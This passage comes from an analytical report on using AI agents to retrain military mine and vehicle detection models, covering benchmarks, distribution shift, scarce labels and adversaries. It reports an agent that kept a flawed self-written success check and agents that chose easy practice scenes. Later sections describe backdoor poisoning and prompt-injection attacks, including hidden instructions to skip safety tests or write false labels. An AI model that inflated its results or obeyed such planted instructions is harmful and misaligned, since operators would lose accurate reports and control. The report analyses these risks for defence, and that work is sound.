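Training and tuning should work fairly well without internet access, since the agents that Kampa and colleagues tested didn't have it either. But finding data is much harder without public collections to search. Someone has to copy useful datasets, models and software onto a closed network beforehand and keep them up to date.

### Comparing the job step by step

The table compares AMMO's version of the job with the civilian evidence. "Supported" means that agents have done the step well in several independent tests, none of which used military data.

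| Step | How AMMO does it | Civilian evidence about agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a model fails | Software monitors it and developers investigate | Benchmark tasks start after someone has defined the problem | Untested |
| Getting recordings back | Vehicle surfaces and software moves the files | None | Untested |
| Cleaning and sorting data | Developers use tools that group similar recordings | Good results, but mostly with text | Partly supported |
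| Labelling a new kind of object | Not described | No benchmark requires new labels from the world | Untested |
| Training and tuning | Contractors' developers | Strong results on Kaggle, on RE-Bench and at Meta | Supported |
| Repairing failed runs | Contractors' developers | Good at crashes, weaker at mistakes with no error message | Partly supported |
| Choosing and testing a model | Developers validate it before release | Fairly good choices when people supply an independent test | Partly supported |
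| Fitting the model to the vehicle | Compiling software | One company's example of shrinking a model, and some models that failed to load | Partly supported |
| Putting the model into use | Remote update at the surface | Agents at YouTube deploy changes, where errors do little harm | Partly supported |

Agents do best on training and tuning, which AMMO still leaves to skilled developers. This supports premise 5, because an agent could take over this expensive work without changing the rest of the pipeline. But side-scan sonar images look quite different from the photographs that most ready-made image models were trained on, so an agent that relies on such models may get a weaker start than it would on Kaggle.

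The untested steps differ in what they require. Returning data from a vehicle depends mainly on equipment, and ordinary software can manage the transfer. An agent could plausibly learn to notice failures from monitoring alerts, and researchers could build a benchmark for that without secret data. Labelling an unfamiliar object depends on divers, recovered mines or intelligence reports.

The Navy could test much of this without using an agent on a mission. It has already completed several updates, starting with the 2023 exercise. If it kept the recordings, labels and models, it could give an agent only what the developers had at the start of an update, let it work for a week, and compare its model with the developers' model on images that weren't used to develop either one. Repeating this for several past updates would show whether the agent is consistent, how often it needed a person's help,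 and for what.

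## Changed conditions and few labelled examples

The Navy has to retrain its mine-hunting models because conditions differ from one sea to the next. The tests in which agents do best rarely include such a change, so they don't show whether an agent could cope with it, even when nobody is trying to defeat the model.

### Where the Kaggle test data come from

Chan and colleagues made most of MLE-bench's hidden tests by setting aside part of Kaggle's public training data, usually 10%. They kept only competitions whose original training and test data came from the same distribution, because otherwise they couldn't have rebuilt the test this way.

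A few of the tests are harder. One on lung disease uses patients who don't appear in the training data, and one on fashion shopping uses the last week of purchases. The speech task would be harder if its program put different speakers in the training and test data. The organisers of a wildlife competition, described in *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020), wanted models that recognise animals at camera locations absent from the training data. MLE-bench includes this competition with a new split. Chan and colleagues give the split's size but don't specify whether the training and test images come from different cameras.

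A high medal rate therefore shows that an agent can build a model that works on more data of the same kind, but not how much of the accuracy would survive a new camera or a new season. If every badger in the training photos walks past the same fence, a model can learn to recognise the fence and still score well on a hidden test that uses photos from the same camera.

### What a new place does to a model

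Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The badger model would be affected by it in a wood without a fence. A sonar model trained on flat sand might learn to recognise a mine by a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. On a rocky seabed, boulders produce the same pattern and cause false alarms. In mud, a half-buried mine casts less of a shadow, and the model may miss it.

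Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets to measure the effect of such changes. They treat data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, and distinguish two kinds of shift:

- Domain generalisation: the model meets domains that were absent from its training, such as a new sea.
- Subpopulation shift: the model meets familiar domains in different proportions, such as more snow than before.

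The second kind can greatly reduce a model's performance even when nothing new appears. Suppose a drone model finds 90% of vehicles on grass and 50% on snow. If 95% of the test vehicles are on grass and the rest are on snow, it finds 88% overall. In a winter when 95% are on snow, it finds 52%.

On all ten datasets in *WILDS*, models with standard training did substantially worse after the shift, and existing methods for dealing with shift didn't close the gap. For example, a model that classified land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. But Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which the shift did harm, and they also list some in which it didn't, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different places. *WILDS* therefore shows that a shift can make a model much less accurate, but not how often this happens. A unit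 moving to a new sea needs labelled recordings from there to find out whether its own model does worse.

Adding computer-drawn snow to summer pictures is a poor substitute for using real winter pictures. Koh and colleagues point out that a model can withstand artificial changes to its pictures and still fail under real ones. They cite earlier work in which a method that improved results on a standard set of pictures consistently worsened them on satellite images.

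It is better to hold back all the data from one domain for validation. If a navy has recordings from three seas, its agent can train a model on two and validate it on the third, which is closer to the real task than MLE-bench's usual split. This works only if someone logged where each recording was made.

### Models that agents built for new hospitals

Tests of agents on shifted data are still rare. *FML-bench* (2026) includes a task where agents must make a model work on unfamiliar data, but the data are recoloured handwritten digits, which Koh and colleagues consider a poor guide to real shifts. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026) reports that a model built by a coding agent for tumour images scored between 0.694 and 0.807, depending on the scanner. There was only one run and no human-built model for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether these scores are good.

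The most direct evidence comes from *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 15 prediction tasks based on medical records. Five of the tasks tested the finished model on patients from a different study, hospital or period. The agents used a fairly small language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and had 12 hours per task and no internet access. They never saw the test results.

The best agents lost almost no performance under three of the shifts, but the fourth was severe. There, the agents had to build a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hourly intensive-care records. In one version, the training data came from two hospital systems. In another, it came from only one of them, and the model was tested on the other. A third version added 500 labelled patients from the test hospital. A perfect model would score 1, and one that never raises an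 alarm would score 0.

| Who built the model | Training data from both hospitals | Training data from the other hospital only | Other hospital plus 500 local patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.446 | 0.231 | 0.299 |
| Autoresearch (Codex told to test one change at a time) | 0.440 | 0.268 | 0.253 |
| AIDE | 0.415 | 0.168 | 0.217 |
| No agent: a simple model with fixed settings | 0.381 | 0.199 | 0.248 |

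Codex's score fell by almost half at the new hospital, and so did the simple model's. Codex still scored higher, so some of the benefit of its work carried over, but it was no more robust to the shift. Adding 500 local patients to the training data recovered about a third of what Codex had lost and gave Autoresearch no clear gain. These patients made up only 2.4% of the training set, so a model that gives all patients equal weight would still learn mostly from the old hospital.

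The true loss may be smaller than it appears in the table. The scores in the first column come from patients at both hospitals, while those in the other columns come only from patients at the new hospital, who may be harder to predict. Each agent also had only three runs per task, and the results varied a lot between runs.

In another task, predicting deaths in intensive care, performance barely fell when models were tested on new hospitals. The training data for that task came from many hospitals, whereas the sepsis data came from one system. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this fits the idea that varied training data helps a model cope with new conditions. A navy may therefore gain more from recordings made in a new sea than from many more recordings made in a sea it has already covered.

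The agents also rarely looked for weaknesses that nobody had mentioned. They checked results by patients' age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs. When Zhou and colleagues added accurate risk estimates to one task's stated goal, the average error in those estimates fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the models still ranked patients about as well as before. Telling an agent to get good results in every domain might similarly make its models more robust, but the study didn't test this.

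### Fifty labels and twenty models

Even an agent that knows about the shift has to measure its progress on labelled examples from the new conditions, and these may be few. Suppose it has 50 labelled examples of vehicles in snow and uses them to compare 20 models, each with a true detection rate of 70% in snow.

When a model with a true detection rate of 70% is tested on 50 examples, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If an agent reports the best of 20 such scores, and the scores are independent, the reported score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 12 points, too high. The agent will therefore report a detection rate of about 82%. With 2,000 examples, the standard error is about one point, and the agent will report about 72%.

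Few labels also make it hard to find the best model. Suppose one of the 20 models truly detects 75% and the others 70%. The agent picks the better one only about one time in six with 50 examples, but almost always with 2,000. Researchers have measured selection gaps on Kaggle tasks mostly with much larger validation sets, so their results probably understate this problem.

These figures assume that the chance errors in the models' scores are independent, as they would be if each model had its own 50 examples. In practice an agent tests all of its models on the same examples, and a truck behind a snowdrift is hard for every model. The scores therefore rise and fall together, and picking the best score exaggerates the model's performance less. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration halves to about 6 points, and the agent reports a score of about 76%. The 50 examples may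 still be unusually easy or hard as a group, and comparing the models can't reveal this.

The usual remedy for exaggeration is a separate test set, but 50 examples are too few to divide. If the agent chooses its model with 25 and tests it on the other 25, the test is unbiased but has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 320 labelled vehicles. They also have to be different vehicles in different places, because 320 frames of one parked truck contain little more information than one frame.

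### When the truth arrives late or never

An agent working on Meta's search suggestions can learn from what millions of people click on. When a drone model classifies an object in a wood as a truck, people may not find out whether it was right until weeks later, if at all. A unit that can retrain in a week, as Project AMMO can, gains little from that speed if correct labels take a month to arrive.

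Partial feedback can be worse than late feedback because it can look reassuring. Troops are more likely to check places where the model raised an alarm than places where it didn't, so they learn about false alarms but seldom about missed vehicles. The table gives an invented example in which a new season halves the number of vehicles the model finds.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
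| Vehicles present | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 70 | 35 |
| False alarms | 30 | 15 |
| Share of alarms that prove correct | 70% | 70% |
| Share of vehicles found | 70% | 35% |

If troops check every alarm, they will find that 70% are correct both before and after the change. The number of alarms has halved, but that could mean either that more vehicles are being missed or that there are fewer vehicles. If an agent retrains only on the checked alarms, its training data will leave out the missed vehicles, which are the examples it most needs.

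To find the missed vehicles, someone has to look through a random sample of footage in which the model reported nothing. This is slow when vehicles are rare. If one frame in a thousand contains a missed vehicle, a person has to look at about 50,000 frames to find 50.

### Agents that practise on robots

Robotics offers some evidence about agents that learn from physical results. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve robots through practice on 330 simulated tasks and five tasks with a real two-armed robot. An external evaluator compared pictures taken before and after each real-robot attempt, so the agents learned the result at once. *SEAR* therefore doesn't measure the effect of late feedback, but in some simulated runs the agent received no outside verdict.

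In one such run, an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote its own program for judging success. It calibrated the program on 16 attempts, only three of which were failures, and by chance nothing moved in any of those three. The program later classified 699 attempts as successes, and 91% of those classifications were wrong. The agent saved the mistaken verdict in its notes as a fact, later sessions relied on it, and nothing in the process corrected it. The run's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up that avoided this mistake.

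Real feedback can also mislead if the agent controls what it practises on. On the real robot, practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six runs reached that point, and their programs then faced ten scenes arranged by a human operator. Only one succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in four. The agents had reset the scenes themselves during practice and had rarely created difficult ones. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, but 6 of the operator's 10 scenes did. An agent that picks its own test pictures for a drone model could also make them too easy.

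Immediate feedback seems to help a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% when it ran the robot with a program it had finalized beforehand, and 88% when it looked at the scene and chose each movement as it went. The comparison is based on one practice run per task and a handful of test scenes, but a gain that large is unlikely to be all luck. A drone model in the field gets no such feedback, and neither does the agent that has to retrain it.

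### Whether pretrained models can make up for missing labels

A defender of agents can reply that an agent can start with a large model already trained on millions of pictures, which should need fewer new labels, and can try more fixes in a night than an engineer can in a month.

*SEAR* gives some support to the first part of this reply. Opus 5 wrote control programs and also fine-tuned a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. When Wang and colleagues moved the camera in the simulator, the control programs succeeded in 9% of attempts, because they relied on the old camera position, while the fine-tuned model succeeded in 69%. Under larger changes, however, the fine-tuned model had no consistent advantage.

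| What the test changed | Control program succeeds | Fine-tuned model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting positions | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| The task | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| The task and the simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

In the last two rows, the agent had also practised without an outside verdict, so the drop isn't due to the new tasks alone.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models. Their broad training makes them fairly resistant to mild shifts, but their performance can fall abruptly under severe ones. For a large image model, snow on a familiar tank may be a mild shift, while sonar pictures are probably a severe one because they are so unlike photographs. Agents themselves have also struggled with specialised images. *ReX-MLE* (2025) reports that most agent submissions to 20 medical-imaging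 challenges ranked at the very bottom against human experts, although agents have improved a lot since then.

The evidence that pretrained models need few labels is mixed. In one of *SEAR*'s simulators, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 94% of attempts at tasks for which the agent had collected at least 300 successful demonstrations, and in 21% of attempts at tasks with fewer than 50. Hard tasks also produce fewer successful demonstrations, so the shortage may explain only part of the difference. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results from a coding agent on 12 medical-imaging tasks. In one version of a wrist-fracture task, only 425 training images had boxes around the fractures. But another 7,637 were labelled as showing a fracture or not, and a unit facing a new kind of vehicle may have no comparable set of labelled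 images.

The same study gives the best example of an agent's remedy helping beyond the original data. A model that looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it would be less useful for patients who hadn't yet been treated. Clinicians used their practical knowledge of what would change to guide the agent, which did the engineering. A measure of the model's reliance on the drain then fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and its results on X-rays without drains improved in every group of patients, including groups from outside the training data. Sonar operators could guide an agent in the same way on a model that looks for mines.

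When labels are few, trying more remedies inflates the reported performance. If the agent in the earlier example compared 200 models instead of 20 on its 50 vehicles, it would report a detection rate of about 88%, even though the models would still truly detect only 70%. Extra attempts help only if there are enough labels to tell which ones worked.

Human engineers would have the same 50 labels, and they can also fool themselves. None of these studies compares agents with engineers on the same shifted data, so an agent could perform poorly in a new sea and still do better than the people it replaces. The Navy could check this by testing an agent on past updates that include a move to a new sea.

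## An opponent who reacts and tampers with the data

The last test of premise 5 is an opponent who wants the retrained model to fail. Such an opponent can act in three ways:

- Changing appearance: painting, covering or imitating equipment so that the model misses real targets or reports false ones.
- Corrupting the data: getting misleading pictures or wrong labels into the data from which the model learns.
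- Misleading the agent: placing text or files where the retraining agent will read them, so that it does something its operators didn't ask for.

| Act | Steps of the job it affects | Included in benchmarks of agents as engineers? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing appearance | Noticing the failure, collecting and labelling new pictures | No |
| Corrupting the data | Cleaning, labelling and training, and also testing if the test pictures come from the same source | No |
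| Misleading the agent | Any step in which the agent reads outside material | No, but security researchers test it separately |

MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PostTrainBench and FT-Bench include no opponent. Their data can contain errors or leak the answers, but nobody has altered it to harm the agent's model, and nobody reacts to the finished model. Evidence about opponents therefore has to come from the war in Ukraine and from security research.

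### Tyres, stripes and dummies

In 2023 Russia began covering parked bombers with tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. This is a clear official statement that a cheap change of appearance can defeat recognition models, but Moore didn't give a failure rate or name the models.

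In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian trucks with bold white patterns over their dark green paint. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, counted at least two designs within days. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the painted trucks no longer look like the images the drones' model learned from, a distribution shift that the opponent caused deliberately.

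It is unclear how well the stripes work. Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said that they don't prevent strikes in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). But Kolesnyk has an interest in dismissing Russian countermeasures, and most drones in this war still have human pilots, according to Hunder's *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026). A pilot's success is weak evidence of how a recognition model would perform. Thermal cameras may also detect the vehicles despite the stripes, because paint doesn't hide an engine's heat. Newdick adds that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

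Decoys, by contrast, are meant to make the model report something that isn't there. The best-documented case involves radar instead of cameras. Russia mixes its attack drones with unarmed ones that look similar on radar, and *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that these made up half of the drones in some attacks. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Maurin's company makes decoys, but Maurin acknowledges that their effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis. A new decoy may work at first, but a model can then learn to recognise it by training on confirmed examples.

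Newer reports show that Russia still uses decoys, but they don't show that models misclassify them. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in trenches. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026) describes conspicuous dummy launchers placed near well-hidden real ones, apparently to deceive human drone operators.

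Retraining can be the wrong response when an opponent changes how its vehicles look. In June 2026 a partisan group reported that Russian forces near Crimea were disguising military vehicles as civilian trucks (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*). A model that learns to flag these vehicles may also flag real civilian trucks. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the researcher Branka Marijan similarly warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern, such as the zebra stripes, could react to a logo on a civilian vehicle. An agent whose only goal is to find more disguised vehicles has no reason to avoid such errors unless people include enough civilian trucks in the test.

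### Wrong lessons in the training data

An opponent who can alter training data may try to plant a backdoor, a learned link between a certain mark and a wrong answer. *DETOUR* (2026) describes how an attacker would want a backdoored object detector to behave: it misidentifies marked objects but works normally on clean data. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same pattern. A hidden test set protects well against an agent's own mistakes, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the test images contain the mark.

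*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how well this works on military vehicles. The researchers collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a visible mark to some of the training pictures and labelled the objects in those pictures as military trucks. Then they fine-tuned two common detectors and measured how often the mark made a detector report a military truck. The table shows the results for the newer detector, YOLOv10, across nine sizes of mark. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

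| Share of training pictures corrupted | Attack succeeds | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The attack had to alter a large share of the data to work, and at that level it visibly damaged the model. The usual comparison with the model already in use would probably have stopped the release. The detectors also mistook many unmarked objects for trucks, often at a rate similar to that for marked objects, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the harm than the mark did.

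This is reassuring for large collections, since an opponent would have to corrupt a million of the 5 million frames on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform to reach 20%. But in a quick update with 300 new pictures, 20% is only 60, and an opponent who knows where the drones fly may be able to arrange what many of them show. The study also covers only one kind of attack on one small dataset. Earlier researchers used the same attack and detector on two large civilian datasets and reached success rates of 49% and 76% with 30% of the data corrupted, while Liezenga and colleagues reached at most 29% with the same share.

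They also built a program to find suspicious pictures. It learns to compress and rebuild photographs, then flags pictures with a region that it rebuilds badly. It separated marked from clean military pictures with an AUROC of 0.94 out of 1. Ordinary public photographs were enough to train it, so a unit wouldn't need a large collection of military pictures known to be clean. An agent could run this check on every new batch. But the program examines only the picture, so it can't detect a normal picture with a wrong label.

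An opponent can also get wrong labels into the training data without a break-in, just by changing how things look. If an annotator mistakes a good decoy for a tank, the decoy enters the data labelled as a tank. Labelling software can make the same mistake.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Camouflage and corrupted data threaten human engineers as much as agents. Using an agent adds a new risk called prompt injection, in which someone places text in a file, web page or program output so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An engineer who found an instruction to skip the safety test in a dataset's description would be suspicious, but an agent may obey it.

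Measured attack success rates range from under 3% to about 90%. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 2.5% of attempts against coding agents succeeded, as did 4.8% of attempts against agents using other tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested many models on 40 tasks and classified 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), where coding agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 family controlled physical machines, hidden instructions worked in 82% to 91% of cases. No model asked for confirmation before acting in any recorded episode, which raises concern about unattended use.

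These figures don't form a trend. The competition divides successes by all conversations people started, including those in which they never submitted an attack. The studies also differ in their tasks and in what they count as success. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5 (12.6% against 26.3%), but the small GPT-5-Nano was safer than both.

Even a 2.5% success rate is high if the opponent can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 28 would give a better-than-even chance of at least one success, and 100 would give a 92% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that ignores one instruction will probably ignore similar ones. An opponent trying to reach an agent on a closed network would also get fewer tries and seldom learn which ones worked.

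The results closest to retraining come from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), where language models turned industrial documents into inspection reports, maintenance predictions and similar records. Hidden instructions worked in 65% of 3,000 trials. The easiest goal was making the model write something false, which succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. In a retraining job, the false output could be a label or a test result. A separate scoring program outside the agent's control would still report the true test result, but it wouldn't correct false labels.

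An agent's exposure to tampering depends on what it reads. Agents such as TREX and ml-intern search for papers and public datasets, any of which could contain hidden instructions. On a closed network, an agent sees only its own side's recordings and whatever someone has copied there, so the isolation that makes data hard to find also protects the agent.

### Agents that attack models

To retrain a model against an opponent, an agent needs some understanding of how models can be made to fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this understanding from the attacker's side. Each agent received 1,000 pictures and the code of an image classifier with a built-in defence, and had to alter the pictures slightly so that the classifier got them wrong. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

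The benchmark contains 51 defences from published research and 24 simplified versions used as exercises in a self-study course. Results on the exercises were again a poor guide to performance on real code. The agent that did best on the real defences, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the exercises but about one in eight of the real defences.

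Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack methods for language models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an automated researcher looked for weaknesses in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Its attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average, versus 33% for the strongest earlier search method. Both studies tested attacks on language models, so they don't show how many of the 51 image defences a current agent would break.

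None of the three studies measures whether an agent can build an image model that withstands attack, which is probably harder. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed were ineffective, so human experts have often failed at it. But a retraining team could use an attacking agent to look for weaknesses in each new detector before release. *Claudini* recommends automated attacks of this kind as a minimum test for any defence. Such attacks would only partly test a vehicle detector, because changing a picture file is much easier than changing how a truck looks from every angle.

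### How long a fix takes and how long it lasts

The contest over appearance depends on how quickly a team can field a fix and how soon the opponent makes it useless.

share of time covered = time the fix lasts / (time to make the fix + time the fix lasts)

Suppose an update takes 6 days, roughly what Project AMMO achieved, and the opponent adapts 10 days after the new model enters service. Each cycle then lasts 16 days and the model works for 10 of them, or 63% of the time. If agents cut the update to 2 days, the model works for 10 days out of 12, or 83%.

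Moore described a much worse case, in which a fix takes six months and the opponent replaces the tyres with something else the day after it is ready. The model would then work less than 1% of the time. Even if each fix took only six days, the model would work one day in seven.

The formula leaves out the time the team needs to notice the failure and collect labelled pictures of the new appearance. The next table adds that time, with a fix that always lasts 10 days.

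| Days to notice the failure and collect labelled pictures | Covered with a 6-day update | Covered with a 2-day update | Gain from faster training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 83% | 21 points |
| 7 | 43% | 53% | 9 points |
| 14 | 33% | 38% | 5 points |
| 30 | 22% | 24% | 2 points |

Collecting new pictures could easily take weeks. Humphreys thinks that retraining for the striped trucks would take thousands of pictures, after which the Russians could change the pattern. If drones record 100 usable pictures of striped trucks a day, collecting 2,000 takes 20 days. An agent could shorten this by adding artificial stripes to stored pictures of the same trucks, since only the paint is new. It could also train on many invented patterns before the opponent uses them, though Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of patterns. The team would still need real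 pictures for testing.

The formula also treats the model as either working or useless. Suppose instead that it finds 70% of vehicles when it is up to date and 35% when it is not. With no delay for noticing and collecting, cutting the update time from 6 days to 2 raises the average detection rate from 57% to 64%, which is useful but smaller than the rise from 63% to 83%.

The opponent's 10 days isn't fixed either, since a successful fix may prompt the opponent to adapt sooner. But repainting a fleet of trucks takes people, paint and time, and agents can't do it. If the retrained model still recognizes the old patterns, the opponent has to find a new one each time. A side that can update its model with little effort could make repainting not worthwhile for the opponent.

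### Speed and predictability

The best argument for agents in this race is the amount of work. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from an American policy group, states that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than Cold War analysts processed in a year, and that no workforce can keep up unaided. Each part of the front may also need its own model, because one brigade may paint stripes while another uses nets. Agents could maintain many such models at once. Moore himself proposed that the people who use a model should be able to label new pictures and have it retrained without their own AI development team. A soldier who recognises a plane under tyres could supply the labels, and an agent could do the engineering that same night.

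The best argument against unattended agents is that an opponent can learn how they react. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a security system built from one family of models behaves predictably, which helps an attacker. Retraining could have a similar weakness, because if a system always retrains on what its drones have recently seen, the opponent has some control over what it learns. For example, the opponent could display dummy launchers until the model learns to ignore them, and the model may then ignore real ones too. The opponent could also make frequent harmless changes that use up the experts' labelling time or trigger repeated hurried updates with little testing. Human engineers can fall for the same tricks, but they are more likely to ask why the opponent has suddenly put its launchers in the open.

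People can check for tampering without giving up most of the speed. Suppose an agent does the update in 2 days and people then spend a day checking where the new pictures came from, whether the opponent could have staged them, and whether the model still passes its older tests. With no other delays, the extra day lowers coverage from 83% to 77%. If noticing the change and collecting new pictures take 14 days, it lowers coverage only from 38% to 37%. A day of human review therefore makes little difference in the slow cycles that seem most likely. It lowers coverage most when the opponent adapts within a day or two, but even then a quick release is worth little if the opponent chose what the model learned.
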